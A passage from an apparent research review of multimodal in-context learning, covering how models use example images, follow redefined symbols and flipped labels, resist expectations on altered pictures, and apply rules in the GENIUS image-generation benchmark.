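| Palindromes | 30.3 / 38.3 / 96.0% | 28.3 / 28.7 / 29.3% | 32.7 / 38.0 / 42.0% |
| Film characters | 23.0 / 24.3 / 83.3% | 23.7 / 27.3 / 67.7% | 21.3 / 28.3 / 68.0% |
| Average | 36.4 / 41.0 / 77.7% | 26.0 / 29.0 / 42.0% | 23.0 / 27.9 / 44.6% |

The text of the examples raised Qwen2-VL's average by 4.6 points, and their images raised it by another 36.7, so the model must have used the images.

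Idefics3 gained only 12.9 points from the images, and about three quarters of that came from sudoku and the film characters. On palindromes and counting, the images changed its score by two points or less. So even Idefics3 uses the images on some tasks.

A flat score also doesn't prove that a model overlooked the images. Idefics3 may have misread the digits in the palindromes or missed the pattern. Stating the rule in words, as Xue and colleagues did, would help separate these cases. Chen and colleagues told Qwen2-VL to learn "the desired operation" from the images, and its operator score stayed at 67%. But the prompt didn't name the operation, so this result doesn't show how well the model does when given the rule.

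Some of the tasks fit the purpose better than others. Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the sudoku puzzles with no examples, presumably because it already knew the rules. Without sudoku, its three averages would be 27.8%, 32.8% and 75.1%, which makes the effect of the images look larger. On the film-character task, all three models scored 21% to 24% with no examples, although they couldn't have known the made-up names. Perhaps the questions listed a few names to choose from.

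The stronger closed model GPT-4o did well when given examples. On operators, clocks, outliers, counting and palindromes, it scored between 2% and 33% with no examples and between 87% and 100% with four, including 100% on operators. GPT-4o was not tested in a text-only condition, but a perfect score on operators would be practically impossible from the answers alone.

### Tasks that don't need the examples' pictures

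Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with only the examples' text and 79.1% with both their text and images. The other two models' scores varied a little more, by 1.4 points for Idefics3 and 2.5 for Phi-3.5-Vision.

The same model gained 36.7 points from images on TrueMICL. The results differ because a VQAv2 question is complete without examples. If the question is how many books are on a table, for example, a photo of a different table with a different number of books doesn't help answer it.

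On such a test, examples can show a model the preferred form of an answer. Zong and colleagues checked this on several older models. One set of questions came from blind people asking about their own photographs. The expected answer is sometimes "unanswerable", and a model that writes "I don't know" gets no credit. When a language model marked the answers by meaning instead of wording, nearly all the benefit of examples disappeared.

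Most of the evidence that models ignore the images in their examples comes from tests like those in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023), which removed these images or replaced them with blank white ones. With Flamingo-type models, this hardly changed performance on question answering and captioning. But removing the image the model was asked about cut performance by up to half on question answering and almost to zero on captioning.

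Replacing the answers in the examples with random words brought performance close to zero. But replacing them with answers to the same question about a different photograph did little harm, even though this could make the examples false. For instance, an example that gives the wrong number of books still shows that the answer should be a number.

The design of these models may be partly responsible. Their text can draw directly only on the most recent image, so an earlier image can affect the answer only through the text next to it. But Chen, Han and colleagues saw similar patterns in Qwen-VL, which has no such restriction.

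A year later, in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues included other tasks and got more varied results. They gave a 9-billion-parameter version of IDEFICS sixteen examples. On question answering, removing or scrambling the examples' images typically lowered the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points. On classification, where each example is just a photograph and a label, the model without the photographs scored only 0.47 points higher than with no examples. On captioning, the examples' text added 31 points and the images another 20.

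The two studies disagree about captions, possibly because they used different models and numbers of examples. They agree on question answering, where a model can ignore the examples' images without doing worse. Classification and TrueMICL show that this isn't true of tasks where those images contain information the model needs. The general claim is therefore too strong. It holds where the images aren't needed, and for weaker models it may also hold on some tasks where they are.

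Images can also affect results without the model using them. A common method picks examples whose images resemble the new one. Chen, Han and colleagues found that this method still helped after they deleted those images, because the examples it picked also had relevant text. On TrueMICL, the method raised Qwen2-VL's score on film characters from 83.3% to 94.0%, but its operator score only from 67.3% to 67.7%. An example with a similar picture probably shows the same character, so the model can copy the name, but copying the answer to a similar-looking expression doesn't help.

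### Turning up the attention to images

For models that give too little attention to the images in their examples, the TrueMICL paper proposes a method to increase it, called dynamic attention reallocation (DARA). In the attention calculation described earlier, DARA multiplies the score for each image position by a factor for that image before softmax turns the scores into shares. It leaves the scores for text unchanged.

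Let $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ be the usual score. For image number $m$ with factor $f_m$, the adjusted score is

$$s'_{ij} = \begin{cases} f_m\,s_{ij} & \text{if position } j \text{ belongs to image } m \\ s_{ij} & \text{if position } j \text{ is text} \end{cases}$$

(The paper's own formula puts zeros at the text positions, which would wipe out the text scores. Its pseudocode leaves them alone, and the version above follows the pseudocode.)

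All the factors start at 1, so at first they change nothing. Training on a task's 30 practice items then adjusts them to make the right answers more likely, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Each image has its own factor in each attention head (one of the parallel attention operations). With four example images, one new image and 32 heads in the first layer, there are $5 \times 32 = 160$ factors.

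A factor above 1 can also reduce attention, because it makes negative scores lower. If an image position and a text position both have a score of 2, they get equal shares of attention. A factor of 1.3 raises the image's score to 2.6 and its share to about 65%. But if both scores are −2, the same factor lowers the image's score to −2.6 and its share to about 35%. In the case that Chen and colleagues measured, the overall share of attention on images rose, as intended, from 28% to 46.7%.

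They compared DARA with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices. They used a very restricted version of LoRA to keep the number of trained values low.

| Model | Four examples | With restricted LoRA | With DARA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL | 77.7% | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| Idefics3 | 42.0% | 45.4% | 48.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 44.6% | 48.7% | 52.8% |

Each task has at most 100 test questions, so a five-point gain on one task could be chance. It is more convincing that, across three models and seven tasks, DARA raised the score in 20 of 21 cases and left it unchanged in the other. Much of the average gain comes from the film-character task, on which restricted LoRA did nearly as well. Without that task, DARA's average gains are between 4 and 5.4 points.

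Too little attention to images seems to be only a small part of the problem, at least for Idefics3. DARA, which trains 160 factors in the first layer, raised the model's operator score from 16.0% to 21.3%, while a full version of LoRA, which trains millions of values, raised it to 67.7%. The operation differs from question to question, so the model trained with LoRA presumably still had to work it out from the examples. LoRA may have improved attention too, but it must have improved something that DARA's factors couldn't.

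DARA also doesn't rely on the prompt alone, since it trains a small part of the model on each task. Factors trained on one task mostly raised accuracy on other tasks by at most a few points, and scores on VQAv2 barely changed. A cruder approach, which made half the attention heads ignore text, produced incoherent answers.

### Finding the rule and giving the right answer

Prompting a small model to find the rule before answering can lower its accuracy. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on eight tasks from VL-ICL Bench and TrueMICL, leaving out those it could already do well. The model averaged 49.7% when it answered directly, about 23% with a basic instruction to think first, and about 40% with an explicit instruction to work out the rule and apply it.

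Training had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples that state the rule before answering, then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers in the right format. The average score rose to 72.3%, with clocks rising from 43.6% to 76.0% and palindromes from 32.2% to 70.8%.

They conclude that making the rule explicit is the key, but their own comparison suggests it mattered less. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples reached 68.2%, achieving about four fifths of the total gain, and did slightly better on clocks. The model still reasoned before answering in that version, so reasoning may well matter, but most of the improvement didn't require showing it how to state the rule well.

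A right answer is also weak evidence that a model has found the rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, using visual logic puzzles from the MMIQ collection. They wrote down the correct rule for 200 puzzles and had three other models vote on whether a model's reasoning contained it. The results below are for prompts with one example puzzle.

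| Model | Right answer | Right rule | Right answer despite wrong rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.5% | 40.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.9% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.1% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.5% | 20.2% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.2% | 2.7% | 22.6% |

Nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's right answers came with a wrong rule, as did a little under half of GPT-5.4's. Guessing could explain most of this. When a model had the wrong rule, it still gave the right answer 21% to 33% of the time, depending on the model. Blind guessing would give 25% if the puzzles have four options.

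Wang, Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that models are poor at extracting rules from examples, but the puzzles don't test this well, because the example was chosen for its similarity to the new puzzle and needn't follow the same rule. Gemini found the right rule in 44.3% of cases with no example, slightly more often than with one, so it was evidently finding the pattern within the puzzle.

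### Symbols defined inside a puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. A system sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. According to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, the system gets two attempts at each test grid, and the set has 1,000 training puzzles and 360 for evaluation.

Some of the puzzles depend on what ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the test, calls symbolic interpretation. These require "symbols to be interpreted as having meaning beyond their visual patterns". In an invented example, a small key in the corner of each grid shows a one-holed shape next to a red square and a two-holed shape next to a blue one. The grid also contains large grey shapes, and the solution recolours each of them to match the key's colour for its number of holes.

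The key can change from one grid to the next, so copying the colours from the examples would fail. The system has to infer from the examples that the corner contains a key, then read each symbol's meaning from the new grid's own key. The task therefore combines an inferred rule with a legend.

When ARC Prize introduced the test in March 2025, at least two people had solved each of its sample puzzles within two attempts, and no leading AI system had solved any of them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes systems that checked for symmetry, mirroring and other transformations. The equivalent in the invented puzzle would be treating the key as one more pattern to flip or complete.

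Scores have since risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 2026 results, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%.

These figures cover all the puzzles, not just those with symbols. Still, the winner can't have failed a large share of the symbol puzzles unless they are rare. If they made up a third of the test, for example, a system that failed 8.75% of all the puzzles would have solved at least about 74% of the symbol puzzles.

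The scores are much weaker evidence about images, because the puzzles are stored as grids of numbers, one for each colour, and a system can solve them without seeing a picture. In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (a different document with the same title), Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026) turn each puzzle into a compact sequence of tokens for a language model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes agents that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard by writing and testing programs that transform the grids. Such programs normally work on numbers too.

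Not all of these systems learn only from the prompt, either. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues adapt their system to each task as it arrives, and Frieder's agents can run a candidate rule on the examples and discard it if the output is wrong. A model that answers the "3 ? 5" puzzle in one go has no such check, though it could do something similar by trying each operation on the examples in its reasoning.

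## When the new meaning contradicts the familiar one

Prior knowledge helped with the arithmetic puzzles, because the unknown symbol stood for an operation the models already knew. It hinders the model when a prompt contradicts a symbol's familiar meaning, for example by making a green light mean stop. Most early research on such conflicts used text alone, and two results from 2023 seem inconsistent on whether larger models handle them better.

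### Film reviews with the labels swapped

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, such as a glowing film review labelled "negative". They did not tell the models about the swap, so the models had to infer it from sixteen examples of each label. The researchers marked answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that ignores the swap scores as well as usual, while one that follows it scores well below the 50% expected from guessing.

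OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. Smaller models' scores hardly changed, and even the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a familiar meaning appears as models grow.

The 22.5% mixes fallback with ordinary mistakes. The model misjudged 9.7% of the texts even with ordinary labels, so following the swap every time would have left it at about 9.7%, not zero. Suppose it misjudged texts at the same rate as before and fell back on the old labels in a share $r$ of cases. Then

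$$0.903\,r + 0.097\,(1-r) = 0.225$$

which gives $r \approx 0.16$. On that assumption, the model fell back about one time in six.

Training Google's PaLM to follow instructions made it worse at using flipped labels but better at learning meaningless ones. Answers were scored against the original labels, so a lower score means the model followed the flipped labels more often. PaLM scored as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version, never fell below chance. With the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points.

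Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the sharp line between small and large models. They tested the LLaMa and Falcon families with every number of examples that fits in the prompt, and recorded both the answers and the probabilities behind them. Smaller models responded to flipped labels too. But even with a full prompt, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 stayed less certain with flipped labels than with ordinary ones on all nine tasks. The models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than ordinary labels, but faster than flipped ones. Adding a sentence that announced the swap helped when the prompt had few examples but made no difference when it had many.

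These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model can give the flipped answer and still have less confidence in it. Kossen and colleagues also changed the labels partway through the prompt, and the models' answers tended to follow whichever labels came last. A definition near the top of a long prompt may therefore have less influence than later examples that contradict it.

Later work disagrees on how large a model must be to learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it covered learned them, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't, because a label like "positive" is tied too firmly to its old meaning. The task may matter as much as the size. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped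 "yes" and "no" in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and found that prompting alone did very badly while further training on the task did much better. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed far more examples to flip its labels than to take on a persona.

### Pi as 462

The other result comes from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public contest the team ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the eleven winning tasks, Redefine, gives a common symbol or word a new meaning and then asks a simple question about it. A typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model chooses between 4 and 3, so guessing scores 50%. The task has 1,244 such questions, and people who checked a sample agreed with every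 answer in it.

In every family of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half the families the largest scored at or below chance. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they have memorised and so follow the prompt less.

This doesn't explain why the smallest models beat guessing. They may have applied the redefinition, or they may have repeated a digit that had just appeared, since the prompt contains a 4, as part of 462, and no 3. A small model that recalls pi poorly and tends to repeat digits would then appear to follow the redefinition better than a large one.

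Size alone can't explain the different outcomes, since PaLM followed flipped labels fairly well but its largest version scored at or below chance on Redefine. The two tests are difficult for different reasons. Flipped labels require the model to infer a mapping from example pairs, which small models do badly. With pi, the prompt states the new value, and the difficulty is in using that value instead of the familiar one. The flipped-label prompt also gives more evidence for the new meaning, with 32 examples compared with a single sentence for pi.

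The amount of evidence seems to matter. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the decline reversed in even larger models on six of the eleven contest tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks showed a steady decline. A few words of context may thus be enough to show a model that the odd request is serious.

Code is a useful comparison because a redefinition there leaves little doubt about what the writer wants. In Python, `len` returns the length of an object and `print` displays it, but the line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) asked models to continue programs after such swaps. Large models preferred the common but now incorrect use, so unclear requests can't be the whole reason models fall back on familiar meanings.

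### The same redefinitions in 2026

The strongest current models have almost no trouble with the Redefine questions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, reran all 1,244. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both chose the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition caused the change. The questions have been public since 2023, and some may have been in the models' training data, but the earlier trend with size no longer holds for these two models.

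DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 63.0%, 13 points above guessing. This is surprising because a closely related version, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did well with definitions in another test. On Wu and Xiao's 761 multiple-choice questions about the made-up vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group, its accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the definitions. Perhaps a business term's meaning is easier to replace than pi's, or perhaps the terse format of the Redefine prompts lowered the newer version's accuracy.

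When the vocabulary questions left out the definition, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. The model had no definition to follow in these cases, even though the errors look like fallback. A definition can easily go missing in practice, such as when a system retrieves a few passages of a contract but not the page that defines "Trademarks" as the names on one list.

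Having the model explain the terms itself doesn't fix this. DeepSeek V4 Flash's own explanations fixed 86 errors and caused 79 new ones, whereas the real definitions fixed 209 and caused 6. Asking again doesn't help much either, since for about 41% of the model's errors, ten further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

Even a definition that works can be fragile. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the older Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairings of 30 words. For example, if "letter" means mouse, then "The cat chased the tiny gray" should end with "letter". On average, the probability of the substitute word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary word fell from 18% to 2%.

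They then added a sentence between the rule and the question. A sentence that used the two words the opposite way round reversed the model's preference, although the same kind of sentence had almost no effect without the rule. An ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs also switched the preferred ending from "letter" back to "mouse".

The second reversal may not be a failure. The prompt redefined "letter" but didn't forbid calling a mouse a mouse, as the extra sentence did. The experiment uses one model of moderate size, so newer ones may be better at continuing to follow a rule. Still, someone who redefines a word would do well to avoid using it in its old sense elsewhere in the prompt, and to specify whether the new word replaces the old one or can be used alongside it.

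### Yes for no in questions about pictures

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, extended flipped-label tests to images. They reversed the answers to yes-or-no questions about photographs in eight demonstrations, so that "Yes" meant the description was wrong. They then asked 500 new questions and scored the responses against the true answers, so a score well below 50% meant the model had followed the reversal.

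No model followed the reversal when the demonstrations were random or had photographs similar to the new one. When the demonstrations had similar wording, the open models scored well below 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the text carries most of the information about the reversal, so similar text makes the reversal easier to detect.

Copying could produce the same result. Suppose the new question asks whether the grass is green, and the most similar demonstration asks the same about another photograph. Grass is usually green, so the demonstration's reversed answer is probably "No". A model that copies this answer appears to have learned the reversal. Copying is easy here because the most similar demonstration comes just before the new question. A better test would choose a similar question with the opposite true answer. For a photograph of green grass, the demonstration would then show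 brown grass with the reversed answer "Yes", and a model that copied it would give the true answer instead of the reversed one.

Wang and colleagues, who edited the stop sign into a diamond, make the related objection that a model can learn to swap "yes" and "no" without looking at any picture. This is the same problem as in the example of the lion called "dog", but with two labels.

GPT-4o answered according to the facts whichever demonstrations it was given. Xu and colleagues speculate that its safety training stops it from giving false answers, but they didn't test this. Flan-PaLM also tended not to flip labels, which suggests more broadly that training models to be helpful makes them treat odd examples as mistakes. That would be reasonable here, since the prompt didn't state that "yes" and "no" had been swapped. Adding that statement would show whether GPT-4o couldn't infer the swap from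 the examples or had treated them as mistakes.

### A game that spells out its rules

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are words on movable blocks. While the blocks "wall", "is" and "stop" stand in a row, the player can't walk through walls. If the player pushes one of these blocks out of line, walls no longer stop the player, who can also use other blocks to make the wall the goal. *Baba Is AI* (2024) turns the game into a test for AI systems. In one level, the player is trapped in a room with a rule that can't be broken, and must build "key is you" to escape by taking control of a key on the other side.

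A wall that doesn't block the way is a conflicting symbol, and the rule is visible on the board. The game is also hard for other reasons. In a typical level from *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing models, the player has to break "wall is stop", build "door is win" and then walk to the green door. A model may understand every rule and still fail by pushing a block into a corner. *BALROG* also lists the active rules in words, so a good score wouldn't show that the model can read them from the picture.

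*Baba is LLM* (2025) describes changing rules as still difficult for the reasoning models of its time. *System1-Arena* (2026) gives scores for TypeSafe AI's model Jev, with three attempts per level. Jev failed all three on a level where it had to create the winning rule, and succeeded once on a two-room level where it apparently only had to reach the goal. A difference of one success is too small to show that making rules was the obstacle, and Jev's results don't show what the strongest models can do. To isolate fallback to the familiar meaning, a test could show a finished board and ask which squares the player may enter, since answering requires applying the new rule but no planning.

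### A peacock with three legs

The most careful study of images that break expectations is by Wang and colleagues (October 2026). It covers five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. Of its 1,160 main pictures, 650 are ordinary and 510 show something unexpected, such as a pink raven or a three-legged peacock.

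Without examples, models often answer "2" for the peacock. Seven of the ten smaller and mid-sized models in the full comparison scored exactly 30.0% on the whole counting task, which suggests that they gave much the same default answers. The altered animals build on *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, a 2025 study by Vo and colleagues, which found that demonstrations did little to prevent such answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier prompts had too few demonstrations, with too little variety in their answers.

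Their own prompts have up to 32 demonstrations. Each answer appears about equally often, and ordinary and altered pictures are mixed as evenly as possible. Gemini produced or redrew both the ordinary and the altered pictures, so a model can't tell them apart by a generator's style. Two annotators had to agree on the answer for each picture, and they rejected 426 of 936 altered candidates.

With sixteen demonstrations, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 27.2 percentage points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 for the 32-billion-parameter one. On ordinary pictures, it rose by 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 for the smaller. The table gives the change for each task, in percentage points.

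| Task | 32B, altered | 32B, ordinary | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Animal colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Facing direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The figures are not fully consistent. Weighted by the number of pictures, the altered columns average 17.6 and 22.6 points, not 15.1 and 27.2. For colour, the paper also reports that the 32B model rose from 70.0% to 96.7%, a gain of 26.7 points, but the table lists 15.3. All versions of the figures show much larger gains on altered pictures, so the main finding still holds, but the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

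The demonstrations seem to have taught more than the answer format, since that alone should have improved accuracy about equally on ordinary and altered pictures. The ordinary pictures left less room to improve, but the 32B model still got about 13% of them wrong without demonstrations, and adding demonstrations didn't reduce that. Both models got worse at counting legs on ordinary animals. Perhaps the odd animals in the prompt made them less likely to give a normal count, or perhaps they stopped relying on the species and couldn't count legs accurately enough without it.

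The direction task is weaker evidence because every altered picture shows an object facing up or down, and no ordinary picture does. The demonstrations could have helped by showing that "up" and "down" are answers worth considering, even though the question already listed them.

The smaller 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL improved only slightly on most altered pictures, and the 8B model lost 11.5 points on direction. Four other families at around 30 billion parameters also improved on ordinary and altered pictures combined. Qwen3.5 27B gained the most, 30.3 points, but part of that gain probably didn't come from overcoming expectations. On a simple version of the direction task with abstract objects, it scored 15.0%, about chance, and 99.9% after sixteen demonstrations. Before the demonstrations, it evidently either didn't understand the question or didn't answer in a form the scoring accepted.

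### What the demonstrations contribute

Several controls show that a longer prompt or a list of answers isn't enough. In one, Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstrations' pictures with blank ones and kept the questions and answers. On all three tasks in this test, the 32B model then did slightly worse than it did with no demonstrations.

On the leg-counting task, the model scored 32.1% without examples and 54.4% after sixteen examples with animals. In another control, it saw sixteen examples of counting coloured circles instead, and scored 43.5% on the same task. The circles can't have taught it that animals in this test have unusual numbers of legs, so about half the gain from the animal examples came just from seeing things counted.

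Demonstrations also helped when the prompt included a sentence supporting the wrong answer. Without demonstrations, adding a reminder such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered the 32B model's score from 33.0% to 28.9%. With sixteen demonstrations, the model scored 51.0% with the reminder and 53.7% without it.

To see what changed inside the models, the researchers sorted the new picture's visual tokens by content, using the logit lens and LatentLens, two tools that match a model's internal vectors to words. For the peacock, tokens that matched "peacock" counted as prior cues because they support the expected answer, and tokens that matched "leg" counted as grounding cues because they support the visible one. Tokens that matched both counted as prior cues, and all of these labels are approximate.

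They then measured how much attention each kind of token received when the model answered. Qwen3-VL uses 256 tokens per picture, so an average token's share is about 0.0039. After sixteen demonstrations, the 32B model's attention per prior-cue token fell by 0.0029, and its attention per grounding-cue token rose by 0.0012. Attention shifted in the same direction in the other three models they measured, a smaller Qwen and two versions of Google's Gemma 4.

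An attention shift might accompany better answers without causing them, so the researchers ran a second test. They gave no demonstrations and blocked the model from attending to the prior cues while it wrote its answer. For comparison, they blocked an equal number of random tokens that were neither kind of cue. The results for Qwen3-VL 32B combine ordinary and altered pictures.

| Task | No examples | Random tokens blocked | Prior cues blocked | Sixteen examples |
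|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting legs | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Animal colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Sign shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| Facing direction | 73.2% | 70.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Relative position | 64.8% | 65.3% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

Blocking the prior cues helped on every task, for Gemma 4 31B too, which is good evidence that recognising the animal or sign caused some of the errors. For colour, hiding the raven's identity helped more than sixteen demonstrations. On ordinary pictures, the same blocking lowered Qwen's scores by 0.7 to 4.7 points on the three tasks tested, as one would expect if knowing the usual answer normally helps.

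The evidence is weaker for direction and position, which have no single expected answer. For these tasks, the researchers blocked the tokens for the object named in the caption, and the gains were smaller. They also blocked the grounding cues after sixteen demonstrations, and accuracy fell by 20.7 to 30.1 points on counting, colour and shape. This drop adds little evidence, since a model that can't attend to the legs will have trouble counting them whichever explanation is correct.

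### Where demonstrations stop helping

The demonstrations greatly improved counting accuracy for some models, but it remained low. On altered animals, Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 4.2% to 35.8% and Gemma 4 31B from 21.3% to 70.1%. Two other models of similar size, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B, improved by a point or less on the counting task as a whole. The demonstrations helped less when the altered animal had four or five legs.

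Wang and colleagues therefore tested counting with plain shapes instead of animals, so the model had no familiar number to recall. They drew 450 pictures, 50 for each number of shapes from 8 to 16. The model did better with demonstrations than without them for some numbers, but worse for others, including 10 and 15. With 50 pictures per number, some of this variation may be noise, but a reliable gain should have shown up across the range. Sixteen demonstrations can lead a model to count when it would otherwise have recalled a number, but they don't make it good at counting.

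### An unexpected picture is not a new definition

These prompts all use words in their ordinary sense. A person can answer "How many legs does this animal have?" without examples, and a model only has to rely on the picture rather than its expectations. When a prompt gives a symbol a new meaning, the model has to use the definition, because the picture can't supply that meaning. For example, nothing in a picture of a green light shows that green means stop.

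This limits what the attention results show. More attention to the legs helps because the answer is visible there. When a sentence gives the new meaning, the model has to combine that sentence with the picture, and extra attention to the picture alone could even make it neglect the sentence. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) reports that visual evidence often overrides memorized facts, so a model could do well on altered pictures and still use a symbol's familiar meaning when a prompt redefines it.

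One part of the study, the prompts with placeholders instead of names, does come close to definitions. When "target shape" always meant the circle, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at naming its colour rose from 52.5% to 84.5%. When "target object" always meant the red one, its accuracy at naming the shape rose only from 61.7% to 64.2%, although it named every shape correctly when the question said "the red object". The model could therefore recognise the shapes but mostly failed to infer what the phrase stood for. But these placeholders are neutral, so the result doesn't show whether the model can resist an old meaning. The chair called "blomwich" and the *GENIUS* tasks that tie an object's weight to its colour come closer to testing whether a model can both follow a definition and resist an old meaning.

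The general method also applies to definitions. Researchers can compare the same task with and without a conflict, then try to restore the right answer without teaching the model anything new.

### Missing ability or suppressed ability

Colour is the clearest case of a familiar answer suppressing an ability the model already has. Qwen3-VL 32B named the colours of plain shapes perfectly, but it got 30% of the altered animals wrong without examples and about 3% wrong with them. High counts are the clearest case of a missing, or at least unreliable, ability, because models still make errors when there is no familiar answer to recall. The three-legged peacock involves both problems. Some models could count its legs once they stopped recalling the usual number, but others still got many such animals wrong.

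If sixteen demonstrations or a few blocked tokens correct an answer, the model very likely had the ability already. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the ability may be missing or the expectation may be too strong for that remedy. With demonstrations, InternVL3.5 38B counted correctly in 89.1% of the circle pictures but stayed at about 30% on animals. It may be unable to tell the legs apart, or it may still be giving the usual number. Blocking the prior cues in that model would help distinguish these explanations.

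For a definition, comparing the blue square with the plus sign can also show whether the familiar meaning is the obstacle. If a model fails only with the plus sign, it probably is. If the model fails with both, the conflict isn't the main problem, even when the wrong answers match the familiar meaning. Before drawing either conclusion, the researcher needs to check that the model received the definition and that the prompt clearly presented it as a rule, because a model that treats the examples as mistakes will also give the familiar answer.

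## Drawing an image by a rule given in the prompt

A model can understand a definition and still return a picture of the desk with the lamp on it. A unified multimodal model also has to apply the rule in the image it generates, without changing the rest of the scene. *GENIUS* (An et al., February 2026), the source of the blue-square rule, is the most direct test of this last stage.

### What GENIUS asks a model to draw

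The benchmark has 510 human-written items across five tasks. An and colleagues report 86, 213 and 211 items for three groups of tasks, and the finer split below is the one that fits their percentages.

| Task | Items | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Implicit pattern | 86 | Pictures in several styles, with a user's preferences; the model draws something new in the preferred style |
| Symbolic rule | 153 | A function $f$ makes an object melt |
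| Visual rule | 60 | A plain blue square removes an object |
| Prior-conflicting rule | 101 | An object's colour determines its weight |
| Double meaning | 110 | "A green hand" is either a novice or a hand with green skin |

The symbolic and visual tasks use neutral symbols, while the prior-conflicting rules contradict common sense. If the rule is that red things are heavy and blue things are light, a seesaw with a small red ball and a large blue one should tip towards the red ball. The double-meaning task does not, strictly speaking, involve a new definition, because "green hand" already has both meanings and the prompt only has to show which one applies.

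An and colleagues tested twelve models, five commercial and seven open. Gemini 3 Pro scored each picture 0, 1 or 2 on three measures, which the paper converts to percentages. For rule compliance, Gemini compares the picture with a hand-written note of what it should show. Visual consistency measures whether people and objects from the reference pictures are still recognisable, on the items where they should be. Aesthetic quality covers realism and flaws such as distorted limbs.

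The table gives rule compliance for seven of the models.

| Model | Implicit pattern | Symbolic | Visual | Prior-conflicting | Double meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nano Banana Pro | 66.9% | 71.4% | 76.7% | 53.0% | 35.5% |
| SeeDream 4.5 | 70.0% | 62.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 35.0% |
| Nano Banana | 56.5% | 60.5% | 68.3% | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-Image | 58.1% | 58.8% | 49.2% | 43.5% | 28.6% |
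| Emu3.5-Image | 41.9% | 35.0% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 32.9% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 34.3% | 35.8% | 39.2% | 25.2% | 29.8% |
| Bagel | 26.7% | 29.6% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 33.5% |

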